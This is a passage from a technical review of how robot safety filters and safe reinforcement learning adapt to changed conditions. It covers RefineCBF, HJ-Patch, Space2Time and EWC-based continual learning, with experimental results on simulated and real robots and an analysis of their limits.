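RefineCBF instead starts the update from the lower of each cell's old value and its new distance, which is called a warm start. The robot in the example keeps its value of −1 and counts as unsafe from the start. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019), Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues proved that a warm start never ends with a larger safe set than the full calculation, though it can end with one that is too cautious. In their simulated examples, which included a quadcopter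 whose mass changed, a warm start was 1.6 times as fast as starting over. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) used the same idea to extend a vehicle's safe set as the vehicle explored.

The starting values can also come from a formula or a trained network. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) gives a cruise-control example that starts from a stopping-distance formula. The formula ignored air resistance and rolling friction, so it was safe but made the car slow down too early. The paper's method, RefineCBF, enlarged the safe set, which let the car hold its speed for longer. The filter was safe even before the calculation had converged, whereas one taken from an unfinished calculation that started from scratch was not.

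That safety depended on starting from a safe formula. If the starting table wrongly rates an unsafe state as safe, the error can spread, because other states from which the robot can reach that state may take on its high value. The 2022 paper states that every round leaves the function at least as safe as before. Tonkens and colleagues no longer claim this for RefineCBF, although they report that it nearly always held in their experiments. They add a more cautious version, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF, which only lowers values until they settle on a set that is safe in the new conditions, and then allows them to rise again.

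### HJ-Patch: updating only the boundary

Most of a table may still be right after a small change, so HJ-Patch updates only the values near zero, which mark the boundary between safe and unsafe states. If the example grid covers distances from 0 to 20 cells, it has 84 states, and only 12 of them have a value between −1 and 1 when the obstacle appears.

After each round, HJ-Patch keeps only the cells whose value fell on its list. It then adds their neighbours, because the formula for r(s) uses neighbouring values, but leaves out any cells far from the boundary. The calculation ends when the list is empty. If the wind gets stronger or the motors get weaker, HJ-Patch puts every boundary cell back on the list.

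HJ-Patch can only lower values, so after someone removes an obstacle or the wind drops, the robot keeps avoiding places that are safe again. RefineCBF can add those places back to the safe set.

*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) tested HJ-Patch in simulation, with all the computing done beforehand. In a cruise-control task with two state variables, the method started from the plain distance to the limit, which ignores braking. The car failed in 14 of 100 runs before patching and in none afterward. The repair took 2 percent of the cell updates that a full recomputation needed.

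They also repaired value functions that a network had learned for quadcopters. The table gives the percentage of flights that became unsafe under a conventional controller, and the number of cell updates.

| State variables | Learned function | Full recomputation | HJ-Patch | Updates, full | Updates, HJ-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 95 million | 7.3 million |
| 6 | 57.3 | 16.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 billion | 16 million |

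The remaining failures probably come from the grids, which had to be coarse to keep full recomputation feasible. The safety proof applies to the grid points, and on a coarse grid the states between them can behave differently. When a learned controller flew the six-variable quadcopter instead, full recomputation raised the unsafe share from 2.3 to 6.1 percent, while HJ-Patch lowered it to 0.5 percent.

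### A simulated vehicle that discovers obstacles

In 2026, Tonkens and colleagues tested whether these methods are fast enough to run during a drive. They simulated a Clearpath Jackal robot that could detect obstacles only within range of its laser scanner. The robot had to keep moving at at least 0.1 metres per second, so it could not stop to stay safe.

One baseline started with a fully computed value function for each obstacle and used the lowest value among them. This method rates some states between two obstacles as safe even though dodging one obstacle takes the robot into the other. Another baseline recomputed the table from scratch after each discovery. Both baselines led to collisions.

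HJ-Patch avoided a collision in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. In the tenth, the computer sent two tables in a row to the filter late, which may explain the collision. RefineCBF collided on the same kind of processor. To keep up, it needed a graphics processor, which can update many cells at once. The researchers ran each test ten times, or five if a method collided every time.

The update rate helps explain why starting from scratch failed. Each round moved the calculation forward by 0.1 seconds, and the computer typically completed one to three rounds per second, so a fresh calculation took between three and ten seconds to look one second ahead.

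A second simulation compared RefineCBF with a filter built around a fixed backup manoeuvre, like the stopping movement in SAFTER. A quadcopter had to reach a goal behind an obstacle while staying in the space its camera had already shown to be free. The fixed manoeuvre, hovering, kept the quadcopter safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacle. With RefineCBF, the safe set grew as new space came into view, and the quadcopter flew over the obstacle. HJ-Patch could not be used here because it cannot enlarge a safe set.

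### Three tests on real robots

The hardware tests ran RefineCBF on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics processor. It updated the table two to five times a second, while the controller and filter ran 50 times a second, using the latest table in the control barrier condition. The researchers compared two versions that both kept recomputing, but only the adaptive version received information about changes that occurred after the start.

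In the first test, a real Jackal had to reach a goal behind a stack of blocks. Three seconds in, the top block fell into the robot's path. The adaptive version backed away and found another route, while the other version drove into the block. The published plots show one run of each, but the researchers describe the outcome as highly consistent across five trials.

In the second, a large block hid a round obstacle hanging behind it. The quadcopter treated all unseen space as free, a common assumption because the alternative is to avoid everything out of view. The adaptive version saw the obstacle after passing the block, converged on a new safe set in less than two seconds and reached the goal in all ten trials, while the other version hit the obstacle in all ten.

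The third test changed the forces on the robot by using a fan to blow a quadcopter sideways as it flew through a narrow passage. The quadcopter started with a small safe set that a network had learned around its hover point. SafeAdapt-RefineCBF enlarged this set during the flight, shrank it slightly when the wind appeared, and then enlarged it again. The adaptive version got through in nine of ten trials, and the researchers suspect that uneven wind from the fan caused the one failure. Without information about the wind, the quadcopter hit the wall every time.

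These differences are far too large to be chance, but they measure the value of the information more than that of the method. A filter with no data about an obstacle will fail to avoid it, however good its calculations. A stricter test would give a simpler filter the same information, as the Jackal simulation did. For the wind, the test would include a fixed safe set computed in advance for the fan at full strength.

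### Before the new safe set is ready

When conditions get worse, some states that the table rates as safe become unsafe. If the robot is already in one of them, no recomputation can help, however fast. In the grid example, a robot 7 cells from the wall at speed 3 could stop in time until the obstacle appeared two cells in front of the wall. Now it will end up 1 cell too far, even if it brakes at once.

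Other robots can still stop at first but lose the chance while the software is recomputing the safe set. At 9 cells and speed 3, the robot could stop with 1 cell to spare. Suppose the filter allows any action that leads to a state with a value of zero or more. If the robot holds its speed for one more step, it will be at 6 cells and speed 3, where the old table's value is exactly 0. RefineCBF needs two rounds to make that value negative, and until then the filter allows the robot to hold its speed. After that one step, the robot can no longer stop in time.

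A robot can travel farther while it recomputes its safe set than while it brakes. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If computing the new safe set takes two seconds and the filter lets the vehicle keep its speed until then, it covers another 4 metres, so its sensors would have to detect the obstacle at least 5 metres away.

The barrier condition treats the function h as fixed, so the filter also doesn't account for how fast the table is changing. If a new round lowers the value of the robot's current state, that drop adds to the one the filter allowed.

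Tonkens and colleagues suggest two remedies. The controller can temporarily aim for the nearest state in the current safe set, or the filter can include the table's own rate of change in its condition. The second makes the filter stricter, but it may require more than the motors can deliver. Neither restores the guarantee. Even with SafeAdapt-RefineCBF or HJ-Patch, which reduce the number of states the table wrongly rates as safe with every round, a robot in one of the remaining wrongly rated states can still crash.

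The convergence proofs also assume that nothing changes during the calculation, so the method suits surroundings that change only occasionally. If an obstacle keeps moving, the software may never finish a table that is correct for its current position.

### Changes the model can represent

RefineCBF and HJ-Patch accept new information about which states count as failures, how strong the motors are, and how large the disturbances can be. The hardware tests covered changes in failure states and disturbances, but none weakened a motor or added a load. A worn motor would enter the calculation as a reduced limit on the robot's actions.

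A safe set can be updated for a change only after the change has been measured. In all three hardware tests, the sensing was simulated. A motion-capture system tracked the robots precisely, and the software received the obstacles without having to recognise them in noisy sensor data. In the fan test, the researchers had already fitted limits on the wind for different fan speeds, and a simulated flow sensor reported the wind when the quadcopter reached it. The quadcopter therefore did not have to estimate the effect of an unknown wind.

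The equations of motion must also be accurate to within the bounded disturbance. If a motor were reversed, for example, a table based on the old equations would converge to the wrong safe set. A method that re-estimates the dynamics from recent movements could correct the equations, but its errors and delay would add to those of the recomputation.

### Robots with more than four state variables

The live updates worked with four state variables: position, speed and heading for the Jackal, and position and speed in a vertical plane for the quadcopter. A robot arm or a humanoid has many more. Derajić considers the calculation too demanding to repeat online for every newly observed scene, and that is still true for robots with more state variables or less powerful computers.

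*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) treats quantities that might change, such as wind strength, as extra state variables. A network learns the whole family of safe sets before deployment, so the robot can look up the one that matches current conditions instead of recomputing it. The lookup is immediate, but the method covers only changes that someone anticipated.

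Recomputing safe sets can also fail if conditions vary from place to place, because each set assumes that the present wind will last. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) treat wind that strengthens along a drone's path as wind that strengthens over time. Their method, Space2Time, learns safe sets for different rates of increase. During flight, it estimates the current wind and its rate of increase, then calculates how long the wind would take to reach the maximum. If the wind is at 1 unit, rises by 0.5 per second and can reach 3, the drone has four seconds to get back to a region that is safe in any wind.

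The researchers simulated 50 flights among buildings, with the wind strongest near the ground. They used four state variables so they could compare learned networks with exact grid calculations. The last column shows how close the drone got to its goals on average, so lower is better.

| Method | Flights with a violation (%) | Distance from goals |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, strongest wind assumed everywhere | 0 | 1.95 |
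| Grid, present wind assumed to last | 96 | 1.09 |
| Grid, Space2Time | 2 | 0.78 |
| Network, present wind assumed to last | 90 | 1.19 |
| Network, Space2Time | 34 | 1.02 |

Preparing for the worst wind everywhere kept the drone safe, but the drone often never left its starting area. Space2Time was nearly as safe when the safe set was computed on a grid, and it got the drone much closer to the goals. When a neural network replaced the grid, violations rose from 2 to 34 percent. Many of them occurred where there was little wind, because the network had learned the safe set inaccurately.

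Space2Time kept a real drone safe in all five trials. The drone had six state variables, and the grid method was too slow for it. The version that assumed the wind would not change crashed in four of five trials. The researchers simulated the wind by adding its effect to the drone's measured position and speed, because real gusts upset such a small drone too easily.

A safe set stored on a grid can be updated in flight, but one stored in a neural network cannot, because training is too slow to run between control steps. Derajić limits the effect of a network's errors by having it learn only part of the safety calculation. Software measures the distance to the nearest obstacle directly, and the network supplies the amount to subtract for the robot's speed and limited braking. This amount can never be negative, so no network error can make a position inside a detected obstacle count as safe,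 though an error can still make the robot brake too late. The approach has produced candidate barrier functions for robots with up to 13 state variables.

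## Simulated robots that go on training after damage

Recomputing a safe set requires equations of motion that still describe the robot, and the old equations no longer do once it has lost a leg. A policy can in principle learn to move again without any equations. *Position* (2026) argues that policies should keep learning after deployment, because a fixed policy either becomes unsafe as conditions change or needs people to step in. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested how safety changes when a policy keeps training as its robot is damaged and repaired. Their robots had no separate safety layer, so the policy had to learn the safety limits along with the task, and any training update could change how well it kept to them.

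### A limit on the average

A safety layer checks each action, but constrained reinforcement learning usually limits only an average. Every step has a cost C, and the policy must satisfy

E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The sum is the discounted cost of one episode, E averages it over many episodes, and d is the highest average allowed. For the running robots in this study, each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, and d is 25. Ignoring the discount, a policy meets this constraint whether it speeds for 25 steps in every episode or for 250 steps in one episode out of ten and never in the others.

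Coursey and colleagues extend this to changing conditions. The policy must stay within the limit in every condition it has trained in so far, and its reward in earlier conditions must not fall by more than a set tolerance.

### Legs that come off and go back on

The study uses three simulated benchmarks:

- The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, earns reward for speed but should stay below 3.21 metres per second. It trains intact, then without its back leg, intact again, and then without its front leg. After that it loses the back leg once more, is intact, loses the front leg and ends up intact. Each stage lasts a million steps.
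- The four-legged Ant follows the same schedule with a limit of 2.62 metres per second, but loses both front legs or both back legs at once.
- A robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, and then do all three again, with 2 million steps for each. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost in each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which reaches 90 when it lies flat. The episode continues after the mug falls.

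In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, a forerunner to this work, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) give a reason for removing whole legs. With milder changes, such as a different mass or friction, a single policy could learn to handle every condition. A cheetah without its back leg has to crawl, so it needs a different policy.

### Catastrophic forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

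When a neural network trains on a new task, it can abruptly lose what it learned on an old one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because both tasks depend on the same weights. A simulated cheetah that has learned to crawl on a damaged leg may have to relearn running once the leg works again.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

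L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is a weight in the network and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task. Fᵢ measures how important that weight was to the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight that pulls it back towards its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

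Suppose two weights both equal 1 after training on the old task, and the new task's loss is ½θ² for each, which alone would move both to 0. With λ = 1, a weight with importance 9 settles at 0.9, and one with importance 0.25 settles at 0.2. The network therefore learns the new task mostly by changing weights that mattered little to the old one.

For a policy, Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change how likely the policy is to repeat the actions it took on the old task. This calculation doesn't take safety into account, so if the cheetah used to run too fast, EWC helps preserve that behavior.

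Coursey and colleagues therefore tried two modifications. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Speeding has a cost of 1, so a cheetah running at 4.2 metres per second earns 4.2 − 5 = −0.8 points per step, while one running at 3.2, which is within the limit, earns 3.2, ignoring a small deduction for effort. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) keeps the reward unchanged and divides each recorded step's contribution to Fᵢ by 1 plus its cost, so that weights behind unsafe actions are freer to change. A step above the speed limit still counts half as much as a safe one.

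### Results for the cheetah and the ant

The comparison includes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores cost, and three constrained algorithms. CPO limits each update to a small policy change that is predicted to keep the cost within d. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID subtract a weighted cost from the objective and adjust the weight according to how far the cost is from d. Experience replay mixes stored steps from earlier conditions into the training data.

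The table gives the cheetah's results over five random seeds, with standard deviations across seeds and conditions. Forgetting is the reward lost between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next, as a share of the policy's gain from training. The cost covers all of training and is averaged per visit.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 ± 2,759.2 |
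| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 ± 335 | 0.284 | 830.6 ± 453.3 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 576.5 ± 280.5 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |
| Experience replay | 505 ± 295 | 0.173 | 666.7 ± 1,181.9 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,293.5 ± 3,416.7 |

The cost totals are useful for comparing methods, but they probably don't count every step above the speed limit. On the intact cheetah, PPO's final reward corresponds to an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second, well over the limit, but its cost total there is only about 20,000 in a visit of a million steps.

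CPO clearly forgot far more than Safe EWC. When the front leg came off again, CPO's reward was 976 points below its earlier level (standard deviation 163), while Safe EWC's was 165 points below (standard deviation 186). The gap was also large in the other two conditions.

The difference in cost is much less certain. Safe EWC's cost was about half of CPO's on the intact cheetah (433 against 832), but without the front leg it was 359 ± 613 against CPO's 39 ± 39. The 2025 study found the reverse without the front leg, with a cost of 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO.

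It is also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding it to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.242, and CPPO-PID had the same figure without any protection against forgetting. CPO differs from Safe EWC in its algorithm, learning rate and network size, any of which could affect how much it forgets. Neither study tests PPO with the cost penalty but without EWC, the comparison needed to isolate EWC's effect.

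Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The published results match those of PPO with EWC to every reported decimal place, so the extra term probably had no effect on training. A recorded cost is a fixed number that does not change with the network's weights.

The case for Safe EWC is stronger on the Ant. Its cost was 312.4 ± 65.5, compared with 886.4 ± 85.7 for CPO and 9,181 ± 3,031 for PPO. It forgot less than CPO (0.051 against 0.303) and earned almost the same final reward. Some of the low cost came from slow learning, though, because in the 2025 study the Ant trained with Safe EWC moved too slowly to break the limit for roughly the first half of training.

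### An arm that rarely finished its task

| Method | Success (%) | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89 ± 17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 85 ± 24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 12 ± 22 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 1 ± 2 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO with EWC | 88 ± 17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 14 ± 24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
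| CF-EWC | 79 ± 19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

With the arm, Safe EWC incurred just over a third of CPO's safety cost, but it completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO. It closed the tap in 3 percent of attempts and never closed the drawer. Its low forgetting score means little, because it had learned little that it could forget.

The button task was the only one it completed reasonably often, at 39 percent. Its cost on that task was 42,172 ± 30,739, higher than CPO's 8,388 ± 14,744. Its low overall cost therefore came from the two tasks it almost never completed.

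The settings may explain part of this. Coursey and colleagues (2025) chose the penalty factor of 5 for the running robots by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost. They kept this factor for the arm, although its cost can be 90 times as high, so a mug lying flat takes 450 points off the reward in every step. They also kept the cost limit of 25 for the constrained algorithms, on the grounds that a tilt of 25 degrees is acceptable. But the constraint adds up the tilt over an episode of 500 steps, so a mug that lies flat for a single step can exceed the limit. With settings suited to the arm, Safe EWC, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID might all have succeeded more often.

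### Forgetting how to stay safe

The forgetting scores measure lost reward or success. To see whether a policy also forgets safety, Coursey and colleagues looked at the cost around each change of task. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first moved on from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. The first jump could mean that the policy had not yet learned a safe path to the button. But the cost jumped again when the button task came back, after the policy had trained on it for 2 million steps, which suggests forgetting. Safe EWC had no such jumps.

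In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured the loss of safety directly in Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which a policy must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained policies on one layout until they were safe, trained them further on a layout with the holes in different places, and then retested them on the old layout. After ordinary training, only 10 percent of runs on the old layout were still safe, compared with 60 percent after training with EWC. All the policies had learned the new layout perfectly.

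Very little forgetting is enough to cause this. After ordinary training, the policy still chose a safe action in 88 percent of the squares where a wrong move leads into a hole, but one bad choice on the usual route is enough to make nearly every run fail.

SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues' method, kept every run on the old layout safe. It calculates a range for each weight so that any policy whose weights stay within these ranges chooses a safe action in every risky square. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge. A large enough new reward can outweigh EWC's penalty for changing weights, whereas these ranges are fixed. However, the method needs a complete list of risky states and unsafe actions, which a robot moving through continuous space does not have. It also guarantees safety only on the old task.

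Anisimov and colleagues add that a shield can hide this kind of forgetting. If it corrects every unsafe action, the robot looks as safe as before while its policy gets worse, and the decline shows only when the shield fails or someone removes it. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the actions a policy proposes separately from those the robot carries out.

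### Announced damage and slow robots

In the damage benchmarks, the software signals to the learning algorithm when the robot's body or task changes. EWC needs this signal because it saves the old weights and calculates their importance at that point. A joint that wears out over several months doesn't change at a single moment. If the robot detects the wear late, the weights it saves as "old" have already adapted to the worn joint.

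Even with this warning, every method broke the limits more often just after a change. A robot can stay within an average limit despite a short burst of violations, but near a cliff or a person, a single violation may cause irreversible harm. Coursey and colleagues give rocket engines as an example of systems that must never break their limits, and leave that problem open.

A speed limit is also an unusual safety constraint, because a robot that barely moves obeys it perfectly. Experience replay, for example, had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods on the cheetah and less than a tenth of PPO's cost, but only because the cheetah had hardly learned to run. Limits on falls or collisions would be a harder test, since a robot with a missing leg can fall over even when it moves slowly.

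The benchmarks are all simulated, but Josifovski, Gu and colleagues found similar problems on a real KUKA arm. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a policy that adapted only for reward ran into the arm's joint limits.

### Could a retrained safety layer forget too?

A learned safety layer is also a neural network, so retraining it could erase information that is still needed. Suppose the motor of the one-dimensional ball weakens, and the ball's sensitivity drops from 0.1 to 0.05. An engineer retrains the layer on new data, and later someone replaces the motor, which restores the sensitivity to 0.1. With the ball at 0.85 and the limit at 0.9, the retrained layer predicts that a full-strength action will take the ball exactly to the limit, so it allows the action and the ball moves to 0.95. The original layer would have halved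 the action.

Even when the robot stays the same, retraining a layer's model only on new records of routine movements can make it less accurate for emergency corrections.

The damage benchmarks make these risks plausible but do not demonstrate them. A policy learns from reward, and in the running tasks the reward for speed conflicts with the limit. A model of the robot's dynamics learns from prediction errors, so no reward pushes it to become less safe. The benchmarks are more relevant to safety critics, because a critic's estimates depend on the policy. Josifovski and colleagues trained a network to estimate future cost on their real arm, but they applied EWC only to the policy and did not report whether the cost network forgot anything.

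Network size may also matter. Coursey and colleagues used networks with only 32 to 128 neurons per layer. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained much larger robot models on sequences of ten tasks. When the training data included a fifth of the data from each earlier task, the pre-trained model GR00T N1.5's success rate on those tasks fell by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 25 for a small network trained from scratch. Without old data, EWC hardly helped. On one set of tasks, the model π0 lost 61 points with EWC and 70 without it. These models learned by imitating demonstrations, and the tests measured task success rather than safety.

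Mixing in old data should suit a safety layer, because engineers already train its model on stored records. This protects rarely used knowledge as long as the robot has not changed. After a change, the old and new records contradict each other. For example, training on an equal mix of records from the ball's strong and weak motors would give a sensitivity of about 0.075, which is wrong for both. The model needs an input or coefficient that distinguishes the two conditions. In Adaptive Shielding, the basis weights do this, and the robot can refit them after a repair.

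*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) also keeps safety partly outside the policy. A separate layer tightens its constraints when it detects or predicts denser traffic, more aggressive drivers or noisier sensors. In a simulated motorway merge, this layer led to fewer violations than fixed constraints. But the layer gets the current conditions from the simulator, so here too the robot does not have to discover the change for itself.

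Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from training their safety layer continually, but their robots never changed. To test directly for forgetting, researchers could retrain a layer on a damaged robot, repair the robot, and count the unsafe actions that the layer then allows. Counting only the robot's violations would not be enough, because a cautious policy might avoid unsafe actions that the layer would allow.
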